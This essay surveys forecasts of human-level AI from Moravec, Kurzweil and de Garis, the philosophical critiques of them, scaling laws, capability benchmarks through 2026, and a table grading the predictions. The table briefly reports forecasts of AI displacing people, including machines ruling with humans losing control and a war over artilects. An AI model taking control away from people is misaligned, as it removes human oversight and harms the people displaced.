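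Most leading researchers thought the field needed better ideas. Moravec accused them of snobbery for treating intelligence as a branch of theoretical physics, and asked where space travel would be if rocket builders had waited for universal laws of rocket construction.

A reply from the same month, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), is unsigned but is in John McCarthy's files. Its author doubted that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, but thought the computers of 1976 could reach that level if programmed well enough. The author conceded that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase, but called it "simply false" that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most of their problems.

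He also proposed a test. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 would take 160,000 seconds, about two days, to do everything the visual system does to a single image. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If Moravec lacked only speed, he should be able to give a slow program one picture, wait two days, and get back a description as good as a person's.

This is a good objection to the idea that only speed was missing, but it doesn't answer the argument from trial and error. A researcher who needs a thousand attempts to find a working vision program, at two days each, will take more than five years. On a machine a million times as fast, the same runs take less than three minutes.

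The 1990s gave some support to Moravec. Robotics researchers had worked with about 1 MIPS for decades, because they switched to smaller computers instead of faster ones as prices fell. Their computers then reached 100 MIPS by the mid-1990s, and Moravec recalled that robots began to succeed at tasks such as driving long distances. His *Rise of the Robots* mentions experimental vehicles that had covered thousands of kilometres of highway. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) generalised from such cases, arguing that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware.

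In a discussion that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998) published with the paper, the economist Robin Hanson asked him whose hardware he meant. If the pace of progress depended on the typical researcher's computer, a funder could speed up the field by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else. Hanson raised this as a problem for the thesis, but in the 2020s a handful of companies did something close to this, and the field progressed quickly.

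Moravec also said in that discussion that McCarthy and his followers had made "a giant mistake" by trying to capture only the conscious surface of thought. In *ripples and puddles* he accepted that existing hardware might be enough for reasoning, but called the idea "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second.

### De Garis and evolved circuits

De Garis followed the same hardware trends and thought they would not be enough. In 2008 he noted that the best supercomputers were close to his figure of $10^{16}$ for the brain, yet "far from being intelligent by human standards". He thought researchers still needed to learn how the brain's circuits work, which neuroscientists would do with molecule-sized instruments. Even then, nobody could design $10^{15}$ connections by hand, so he proposed evolutionary engineering, in which a computer breeds the circuits.

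The method starts with random strings of bits, each describing a circuit. The computer builds every circuit, scores how well it does a chosen task, discards the worst and makes new strings by copying the best with random changes. After enough rounds, a circuit may do the task well even though no one knows how it works.

In the CAM-Brain project, which he began in Japan in the 1990s, de Garis bred neural networks inside a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell changes according to the state of its neighbours. A network grew as a set of trails across the grid. Signals travelled down the middle of each trail, and a signal that reached the end made the trail lengthen, turn or split. De Garis wrote the growth rules himself and evolved the sequence of signals.

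He aimed to build a brain of a billion artificial neurons by 2001. His colleague built a special computer, the CAM-Brain Machine, to grow and test, in about a second, tens of thousands of candidate circuits for one module of about 1,000 neurons. It could hold some 65,000 modules, or 75 million neurons, less than a thousandth of the number in a human brain. The planned demonstration was a robot kitten called Robokoneko. Berkeley Lab's *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware* describes a brain of 40 million neurons that would control the kitten by radio.

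Broderick (2002), in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, reposted de Garis's version of what happened next. Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels where he then worked, bought a machine for half a million dollars in 2000. It kept cutting off the power in the building until the laboratory moved. Starlab's chief executive didn't pay the full price, so the colleague who had designed the hardware switched the machine off over the internet, and in 2001 the laboratory went bankrupt. De Garis had seen the machine run for about a month. He said it evolved modules in a few seconds, which he found breathtaking, but he didn't report that a brain was assembled from them. This is one side of a bitter quarrel, and the other two men may remember it differently.

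By 2002 he had turned to quantum computing, and he overestimated its power here as he did in his plans for the artilect. He expected it to make evolution unnecessary. But the best general method of quantum search needs about $2^{N/2}$ steps for a network described by $N$ bits, so the search would never finish for a network described by even 1,000 bits.

De Garis's last large project was in China. *The China-Brain Project*, which he wrote with Zhou and colleagues, set out a four-year plan at Xiamen University with about 20 people and 10.5 million yuan. The team would evolve between 10,000 and 50,000 modules to control hundreds of behaviours of a small two-legged robot, so that a casual observer would feel it "has a brain behind it".

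After six months, in October 2008, they had some simple detectors. They had taken five photographs each of six people, and evolved a network to respond to three pictures of one person and reject pictures of two others. The network then recognised the remaining pictures of the first person. A shoe detector rejected faces about 95 per cent of the time. They had not yet written the software to connect the modules, and had decided to use the manufacturer's program for the robot's movements instead of evolving them. De Garis retired in late 2010, a year before the project was due to end.

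Quarrels and money explain only some of this. Evolution in these projects worked on one small module at a time. People had to decide what each module should do and how to join thousands of them, and nobody understood how to do that. Evolution is also an inefficient way to train a network. Each trial returns one score, which doesn't show which connections to change, whereas backpropagation calculates a change for all of them. Most of the large networks that later succeeded learned through backpropagation, not through evolution as de Garis expected, though he was right that people would not design the circuits by hand.

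### Dreyfus: skill without rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that skilled people don't follow rules. A learner driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has named, while an experienced driver changes when it feels right and can't say exactly when that is. So a programmer who asks an expert for rules will get something like the beginner's rules. Adding more rules doesn't help much, because every rule holds only in normal circumstances, and recognising those would require further rules.

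Dreyfus denied that machines could match human performance. If he was right about every possible program, machines could not displace humanity. He underestimated some rule-based programs, such as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, without any feel for the game. But he was largely right about programs that stored expert knowledge as rules, which tended to fail in cases their programmers had not foreseen.

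Neural networks avoid his argument because they learn from examples, so no one has to put the skill into words. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart acknowledged this possibility in 1988 but suspected that a network would generalise as people do only if it had a humanlike body and humanlike needs. Language models have neither, yet they pick out what matters in an unfamiliar request well enough for millions of people to rely on them. This counts heavily against the brothers' suspicion.

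### Searle: symbols without understanding

John Searle, also a Berkeley philosopher, asked readers of *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) to imagine him locked in a room. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. He looks up the shapes in an English rulebook and passes back the shapes it tells him to copy. The rules are so good that the people outside think he is a native speaker. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

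The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese, much as a brain does although no single neuron does. Searle answered that if he memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system but still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics say that he would then be running a second mind that he has no access to. Neither side has found a test to settle the matter.

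The forecast doesn't depend on whether Searle is right. He assumed that the room answers as well as a Chinese speaker does, so his argument places no limit on what a machine can do. If a machine could run a company better than its managers do, it could put them out of work whether or not it understood what it was doing.

### Penrose: thought that no program can follow

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose made the more threatening claim that human thought includes steps no computer could carry out. His argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) starts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

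Suppose a mathematician's reasoning amounts to running a program $F$. If she knows that $F$ never proves anything false, she can use Gödel's method to construct a statement that $F$ can't prove but that she can see is true. So $F$ doesn't fully describe her reasoning, and the same goes for any other program.

The weak step is the assumption that she can know $F$ never makes a mistake. Mathematicians do make mistakes, and a program that described a whole brain would be far too complicated for anyone to certify. Turing had already pointed out in 1947 that theorems of this kind don't apply to a machine that sometimes gets things wrong.

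Penrose's argument also requires a physical process in the brain that a computer can't imitate, and he proposed quantum effects in tiny tubes inside neurons. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the brain's warmth would destroy such effects within about $10^{-13}$ seconds, far too soon for them to influence thinking.

In theory, a brain could also exceed a computer through the precision of its connections. Zenil and Hernandez-Quiroz (2007), in *On the Possible Computational Power of the Human Mind*, discuss a proof that a neural network could solve problems no ordinary computer can if its connection strengths were real numbers of unlimited precision, because the endless digits of one strength can encode the answers. If the strengths are ordinary fractions, the network can do exactly what a computer can. They note that noise limits the precision of any physical device, and if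 a synapse stores about five bits, the brain falls far short of the precision the proof requires.

Even if Penrose were right, he would have shown only that computers lack one kind of mathematical insight. People run governments, banks and armies without it. And if brains use uncomputable physics, engineers might eventually build devices that use it too.

### Brooks: intelligence needs a body

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, criticized programs that reason about a description of the world. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) he compared how long different abilities took to evolve. Insects appeared about 450 million years ago, humanlike creatures about 2.5 million years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. He inferred that moving around and sensing a changing world was the hard part, and that language and reasoning should come fairly easily afterwards. His six-legged robot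 Genghis had no map or central plan. Simple circuits controlled each leg, and walking emerged from their interaction.

This claim is only about how well programs without bodies can perform. Brooks was building robots because he thought machines could be intelligent, so his argument implies that displacement would take longer but could still happen. Language models have since shown that abilities need not develop in the order he took from evolution. They learned to write, program and prove theorems first, from text that people with bodies had produced. Brooks may still be right about physical work, where text is much less help.

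### Scaling laws

New Savanna (2026), a blog, quotes a vision researcher who spent months at Oxford designing clever network structures by hand. In early 2021, a simple system trained with vastly more computing beat his work outright, and he spent an afternoon walking around the University Parks in shock. He later found that Moravec had made the case for raw computing in 1976.

By then there was a formula for it. Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and recorded each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of a text. When model size and data grew in the right proportion, the loss $L$ fell with the training computation $C$ roughly as

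$$L \propto C^{-0.05}.$$

Ten times as much computing therefore lowered the loss by about 11 per cent, and a thousand times as much by 29 per cent. Some of the study's trends held over a range of more than ten million to one. The loss is an average over every word, and most words are easy to predict, so even a small further reduction may require a model to follow an argument or do a sum.

The formula supports Moravec, with two important qualifications. The first is that results also depend on how developers use the computing. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind compared two models trained with about the same amount of computing. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion pieces of text. Gopher had four times as many weights but learned from about a fifth as much text. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test.

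Better methods have also improved language models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, five years of research has the same effect as a 180-fold increase in hardware. However, the same study found that more computing had contributed even more than better methods.

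The strongest version of the raw-power thesis, that a machine with as much computing power as a brain will match its abilities, looks wrong. Training GPT-3 took about half the $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations that a brain may perform in its first twenty years, and GPT-3 wrote fluently but often failed to follow simple reasoning through. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, over thirty times the brain's total, and GPT-4 still couldn't do many things that a competent adult can. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026) points to a likely reason, which is that Moravec's estimates mostly left out training. Developers can make up for inefficient learning with more hardware, but they need far more of it than he allowed for.

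### What machines could do in 2026

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reported 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. In May 2026 METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but METR's tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

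ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something new. The player must work out the rules and goal of a small game without instructions, and people can solve all the games. The best AI system scored about 0.5 per cent in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 per cent in September with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The 37-point gain came from a better program around the same model, which is closer to the kind of improvement McCarthy had in mind than to the kind Moravec did.

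The best score on the hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems was about 5 per cent in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of the set. This suggests that mathematicians rarely need the insight Penrose described, though it doesn't refute him, since a computer can prove any number of theorems without having that insight.

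A model that completes 16-hour tasks half the time is still unreliable. If its failures are independent, it will complete five in a row only about 3 per cent of the time. METR's tasks also have clear goals and mostly involve software. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Real jobs include a lot of work like this, where it is hard to say in advance what a good answer would look like.

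### Moravec's paradox

Moravec wrote in 1978 that the hardest tasks to automate were the ones "that humans do most naturally", such as seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning. In *Mind Children* he wrote that computers could fairly easily imitate adult performance on intelligence tests, but not the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Other researchers came to call this Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that the brain's machinery for sensing and moving has evolved over hundreds of millions of years, much longer than abstract reasoning has, so sensing and moving feel effortless even though they take enormous amounts of computing.

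Computers now do well at everything on the 1978 list. Under good conditions, they recognise objects and transcribe speech about as accurately as people do, and language models answer most everyday questions sensibly. Robots can also move through busy streets. By spring 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis were giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in American cities.

Progress on manual work has been slower. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence showed a wheeled robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in, though it still made mistakes. In October the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household robot. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO, a person wearing a headset was controlling it from another room, and it still took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and about five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher.

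A year after the first of these demonstrations, *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* still contrasted models that write, program and reason well with robots that struggle at ordinary physical tasks. It also described robotics as confined to the factory, which overlooks driverless taxis. But no household robot has succeeded as suddenly and broadly as GPT-3 did with text.

The raw-power thesis doesn't fully explain this gap. Robot builders can rent the same processors as the companies that train language models, but they lack data. The internet holds trillions of words but hardly any records of what a hand feels as it buttons a shirt. Brooks made this argument in a September 2025 essay on why humanoid robots won't soon learn dexterity. He noted that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors of the most sensitive kind, and that developers were mostly trying to teach robots from video, which doesn't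 record touch. Simulation may supply some of the missing data, and so may large fleets of robots that share what they learn. Until robots have that data, even AI systems that can prove theorems will depend on people for manual work such as repairing the power stations that supply them.

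## From falling costs to dates, and how the dates turned out

The forecast's fourth claim is that people can work out in advance when a brain's worth of computing will become affordable. Moravec and Kurzweil did this with the same short calculation. They estimated the brain's computing speed, chose a budget, and asked how many times computing per dollar would have to double before that budget bought a brain's worth. If a brain takes $R$ operations a second, the budget buys $A$ today, and that amount doubles every $T$ years, the wait is

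$$\text{years} = T \times \log_2 \frac{R}{A}.$$

According to Moravec, a typical research workstation of the mid-1980s cost about $10,000 and ran at 1 MIPS, so $1,000 bought roughly $10^5$ instructions a second. He thought matching a brain would take $10^{13}$, which is $10^8$ times as many, or 26.6 doublings. At one doubling every 18 months, that takes 40 years. Counting from 1988, $1,000 would buy enough computing power to match a brain in 2028.

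Large mistakes about the brain do surprisingly little harm, because the logarithm turns them into a modest number of doublings. This is how many years the date moves:

| Error in the brain estimate | Doubling every year | Every 18 months | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 100-fold | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 10,000-fold | 13 | 20 | 27 |
| 100-million-fold | 27 | 40 | 53 |

Carlsmith's main range for the brain spans a factor of 10,000, so with a doubling time of two years, the date is uncertain by 27 years. The retina-based estimates span a factor of 100 million, which makes the date uncertain by 53 years.

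An error in the assumed doubling time lengthens or shortens the whole wait proportionally. Moravec's date of 2028 assumes that computing per dollar doubles every 18 months. If it doubles every two years, the date becomes 2041, and if it doubles every year, 2015.

The assumed budget shifts the forecast date, as the brain estimate does. Someone willing to spend $10 million instead of $1,000 can buy 10,000 times as much computing and, at Moravec's rate, can match a brain's computing power 20 years sooner. Physics and neuroscience don't determine which budget to assume.

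### Moravec's chart

To choose a doubling time, Moravec spent months in libraries working out how much calculation a dollar had bought over the previous century, according to Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), a Chinese account of a recent interview with him. The series ran from clerks working on paper through mechanical calculators and the vacuum-tube computers of the 1940s to silicon chips.

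A later version, *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998), shows how many MIPS $1,000 would buy, using 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. The lowest point is hand calculation. Moravec estimated that a person doing general-purpose calculation achieves less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction a second. On the logarithmic vertical scale, steady doubling would appear as a straight line, but the points curve upwards. The computing power $1,000 would buy doubled every four years between 1900 and 1940, making calculation about a thousand times cheaper, and every two years between 1940 and 1980, making it a million times cheaper. Moravec put the doubling time at 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s.

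Moravec's date depended on which doubling rate he extended. He judged that the personal computers of 1999 were a million times too weak to do a brain's work, a gap of 20 doublings. Personal computers would close it in 2019 at the 12-month rate, in 2029 at the 18-month rate, and in 2039 at the older two-year rate. He predicted the 2020s, and saw hints in the chart of still faster doubling to come.

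He also used the chart to answer people who expected the trend to stop. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, experienced engineers published reasons why those details could hardly get smaller. In 1996 people had the same worries about 0.1 micrometres. Moravec replied that the first time, solutions already existed in laboratories, and the industry adopted them when it needed them. His history was right, and chips did keep improving, but through redesigned silicon transistors rather than the quantum-interference devices he expected to take over.

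But the pace slowed. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, of the research group Epoch, found in 2022 that the computing power a dollar buys in graphics processors had doubled about every two and a half years since 2006. Someone who extended the 12-month doubling time of the late 1990s would have greatly overestimated later gains.

### Which year did Moravec predict?

Press accounts from 2026, including one by the Argentine news site Infobae, attribute the date 2028 to Moravec. Other writers say he predicted humanlike machines by 2010 and was wrong. Yudkowsky attributed the 2010 date to him in a 2021 essay, and the website The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists it as falsified.

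*Mind Children* gives both dates, but for different machines. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer, which only a large institution could buy, to reach the necessary 10 trillion operations a second before 2010 if the trend continued, and a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030. The dates are about 20 years apart because the budgets differ by a factor of 10,000. He also wrote of "human equivalence" in 40 years, which is where 2028 comes from.

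Moravec did once predict the intelligent machines themselves for 2010, so the critics did not invent the date. But he used a much looser argument, which is hard to take seriously as a forecast. He reasoned that evolution had taken about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, the same again to simple vertebrates, and the same again to people. Technology had gone from electronic switches in 1920 to computers in 1950 and "semi-intelligent" machines in 1980, so another 30 years would bring truly smart machines in 2010.

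Moravec's hardware dates had slipped before the book came out. He recalled thinking in 1974 that an Apollo-scale project could link a million of Intel's new one-chip computers and reach a brain's power in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he had given up on such a project and was hoping for a supercomputer in about 20 years, if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did. In the mid-1980s even that looked unlikely, so he worked out when enough computing power to match a brain would be cheap.

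The date therefore moved from about 1984 to about 2030, mostly because he assumed a smaller budget. Cutting it from $3 billion to $1,000 adds 21 doublings to the wait, while the tenfold increase in his estimate for the brain adds only three. He no longer expected anyone to pay for the technology early, but he had not become much more pessimistic about the technology itself.

Moravec settled on $1,000 because, as he explained in 1998, humanlike machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about that much. Supercomputers of the following decade would be "more than powerful enough", he wrote, but nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of inexpensive people were available. He didn't foresee that a company might spend billions training one system and then rent it to millions of people at once.

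Moravec's dates for intelligence were later than his dates for hardware. *Mind Children* predicted that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by about 2038. *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995), a profile of Moravec, reported that he expected capable universal robots by 2010, fully conscious machines by 2030 and human-level intelligence by 2040. *Robot* (Moravec, 1999) kept the 2040 date and predicted that machines would surpass people by 2050. In *Rise of the Robots*, machines only begin to rival human intelligence by 2050. It is fairest to hold him to about 2030 for cheap hardware and 2040 for human-level intelligence.

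### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a draft report that turned this kind of calculation into a probability forecast. *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* estimated when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning a system that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Moravec had mostly left the cost of training out of his dates.

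Let $S$ be the money a developer will spend on one training run, $P$ the number of operations a dollar buys, $R$ the number of operations that training would have taken with the methods of 2020, and $M$ the factor by which better methods have since reduced that number. Training becomes possible in the first year when

$$S \times P \ge \frac{R}{M}.$$

Cotra took $R$ from several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The smallest is the computing a brain does while a person grows up. At $10^{15}$ operations a second for about a billion seconds (some 30 years), this comes to $10^{24}$ operations. The largest is all the computing done by every nervous system in the course of evolution, which she put at about $10^{41}$ operations. She gave most weight to estimates in between, for a neural network that takes about as much computing to run as a brain does. Training this network takes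 far more computing if it must act for a month before learning whether it did well than if it gets feedback every second.

She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, that better methods would halve the computing needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years until it hit a ceiling. Together these assumptions double the effective computing available to the largest run about 1.3 times a year. Her date is less sensitive to $R$ than Moravec's was, since a 100-fold error moves it by about five years while spending is still growing. But her anchors differ by a factor of $10^{17}$, which would take more than 40 years to cover even at that pace, so the date depends heavily on how much weight each anchor gets.

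Her median date was around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to 2040.

In his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky rejected the method itself, arguing that brains and AI systems use computing so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He cited Moravec's supposed date of 2010 as an earlier failure of the method, but readers replied with the passage about the $10 million supercomputer, which refutes that example. His main objection is harder to dismiss, because nobody has shown that a machine needs anywhere near as much computing as a child or evolution used, and a single good idea might reduce the requirement enormously.

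Chess shows how far the computing needed for a task can fall. Moravec had used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. When playing chess, Deep Blue was equivalent to a machine of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for a person, and he thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. In 2009 a program called Pocket Fritz, running on a mobile phone and examining about 20,000 positions a second, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a grandmaster-level score. The search speed needed for very strong chess had fallen 10,000-fold in 12 years, so a fixed estimate of what the game requires would soon have been useless.

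Cotra probably underestimated how much methods would improve. At the rate Ho and colleagues later estimated for language models, methods alone improve 180-fold in five years, compared with about fourfold under her assumption. But her smallest anchor, the number of operations in a human upbringing, proved too small when used alone. GPT-4's training took about 20 times as many operations as she estimated for that anchor, and the economy did not change as it did in the Industrial Revolution.

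### How the dates turned out

The hardware forecasts are the easiest to grade. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 dual-processor Macintosh computers for about $6 million. Moravec noted that the cluster ran at more than 10 trillion operations a second. That met his supercomputer target six years early. Katja Grace (2015), of the research group AI Impacts, checked his 1997 cost curve against later prices. The curve implied a price of about $1 for a billion floating-point operations a second. She estimated the actual price at $3 and considered that a fairly good match.

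Graphics chips helped make cheap computers faster. By about 2009, according to a writer at the Foresight Institute, roughly $500 could buy a couple of trillion operations a second, sooner than the writer had expected. In November 2020 Sony began selling the PlayStation 5, a complete computer rated at about 10 trillion floating-point operations a second, for $500. That met Moravec's $1,000 target ten years early, if one floating-point operation counts as one of his instructions.

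Hardware is much further from Moravec's target for memory than from his target for speed. In 1998 he wrote that computers had always had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, that the brain seemed to have the same ratio, and that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS and 100 million megabytes (100 terabytes). Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $2,000, does about $10^{14}$ operations a second, which is close to his revised target for speed. The price is also close to his $1,000, which would now be about $2,200 by the inflation figure in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*. But the card has only 32 gigabytes of memory, about 1/3,000 of what his ratio requires.

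Kurzweil's estimate of the speed needed was far higher. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he put the computing power of a brain at $10^{16}$ operations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much by about 2020. In that year $1,000 bought perhaps $4 \times 10^{13}$ standard 32-bit operations a second, about 250 times less. If speed per dollar doubled every two and a half years, the gap would take 20 years to close. Counting the crude 4-bit operations that newer chips can do makes the gap much smaller but doesn't close it.

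De Garis expected Moore's law to reach one bit per atom by 2020. In 2017 IBM researchers stored a bit on a single holmium atom, held close to absolute zero under a specialised microscope. They noted that ordinary disk drives used about 100,000 atoms per bit.

The table gives the position in November 2026.

| Kind | Author and year | Claim | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Moravec, 1988 | $10^{13}$ operations a second for $10 million | Before 2010 | Met by 2004 |
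| Hardware | Moravec, 1988 | The same for $1,000 | By 2030 | Met by 2020 for speed |
| Hardware | Moravec, 1998 | $10^{14}$ in a home computer | Before 2030 | Not yet due; speed close, memory far short |
| Hardware | Kurzweil, 1999 | About $10^{16}$ for $1,000 | About 2020 | Missed |
| Hardware | De Garis, 2001 | One bit per atom | 2020 | Missed, except in laboratories |
| Ability | Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | By 2000 | Missed |
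| Ability | Moravec, 1988 | A general-purpose household robot | About 1998 | Missed |
| Ability | Kurzweil, 1999 | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Not yet due; models have passed short versions |
| Ability | Moravec, 1999 | Human-level intelligence | 2040 | Not yet due |
| Displacement | Moravec, reported by Platt, 1995 | Robots replace people as the dominant form of life | After 2040 | Not yet due |
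| Displacement | Warwick, 1997 | Machines rule and people lose control | 2050 | Not yet due |
| Displacement | De Garis, 2001 | A war over artilects kills billions of people | Late this century | Not yet due |

Kurzweil's forecast about the Turing test may be the next to reach its date. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time. But in 2002 Kurzweil bet on a much harder test, in which each judge interviews each candidate for two hours.

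Good's missed forecast counts less against him because he said only that the machine was more likely than not, and such forecasts should sometimes fail. Other pioneers hedged less. The archive of failed predictions quotes Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, as saying in 1965 that within 20 years machines would do any work a man can do. But because the archive selects failures, it can't show how often forecasters succeed.

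The table supports Moravec's method for predicting the price of computing a few decades ahead. It gives much less support to his dates for machine abilities, since his household robot is nearly 30 years late and the other dates have not arrived. None of the dates for displacement has arrived either, so they can't be tested yet.

### Moravec in 2026

New York magazine published a long profile of Moravec by Dan Kagan-Kans in July 2026. Moravec was 77 and living in Pennsylvania with a severe muscle disease that kept him in a reclining chair most of the day. According to Infobae, Kagan-Kans asked whether the 1988 prediction still held, and Moravec said things were more or less on track and would not take much longer.

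Moravec admitted one large mistake. He had expected advanced AI to consist of hand-designed modules, each programmed with a particular ability. Language models instead develop their abilities from data, and people mostly adjust them afterwards by rewarding good answers. In the 1980s Hinton had worked on neural networks a few yards from Moravec's office at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec had thought the research was a dead end, and he joked that nobody could have expected Hinton's silly ideas to pass the Turing test overnight.

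Moravec was a little hard on himself. In 1998 he had already written that programs learned more of their content from examples as computers grew faster. He expected factories to train robot programs on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own processors, and then copy the results into vast numbers of robots. This is close to how companies now train and distribute AI models, though he did not foresee how little of the programs' structure people would have to design.

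Kagan-Kans called the method crude and the brain estimate doubtful, and noted that computing had not grown along a straight line since 1988. He still thought that Moravec's emphasis on computing power had been brilliant and that the prediction had proved accurate. That verdict is early, since the predicted date is 2028. It also omits the reason AI arrived about when Moravec said it would, which is that developers spent billions of dollars. A $1,000 computer can't train a leading model, and in 2026 it can't run one either. A billion dollars buys a million times as much computing as $1,000, equal to 20 doublings, or about 50 years of progress in graphics processors at the recent rate.

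Moravec greatly underestimated the cost by leaving out training, but he also assumed tiny budgets, which pushed his predicted date much later. These errors partly cancelled out. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* includes a question drafted for him about which part of his forecast was "accidentally right", and this cancellation is a good candidate.

### The newest forecasts

Most forecasters in 2026 no longer base their estimates on the brain, but many still extend a trend until it reaches a threshold. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a small research group called the AI Futures Project, described AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. For much of 2026, the group used the trend in METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete to estimate when AI would reach the level of an "automated coder", meaning an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its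 human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The group's dates have moved in both directions. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75. In April *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thought that task lengths were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He had also cut the length of task that an automated coder would need to complete 80 per cent of the time, from three years of human work to one. By the formula Moravec used for his dates, this second change alone brings the date forward by $4 \times \log_2 3$ months, or about six.

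In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier. They also began to use other trends, such as how much AI speeds up programmers' work, because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any length does.

A much larger change followed in November. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and on 5 November METR reported that AI progress there was running at roughly twice its earlier rate, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It thought AI probably caused most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded five days later in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They defined this as an AI that a company would choose over a team of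 the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

They reached a date of July or September 2027 by extending the recent improvement in AI systems' "research taste" (skill at choosing which experiments to run). Extending developers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. When they used only the runs of their main model that matched METR's result, the median was February 2027.

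That last date deserves the least trust. In August, the chance of so much acceleration by November was below 4 per cent even in the most aggressive version of the model. The group could not explain with any confidence why the model had been wrong, but still used it to predict what would happen next. The other methods are not independent, since several rely on what Anthropic reports about itself.

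The evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic removed the most important data from METR's report, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR also needs the company's permission for its access. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that people should have brought their predicted dates forward months earlier. He still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

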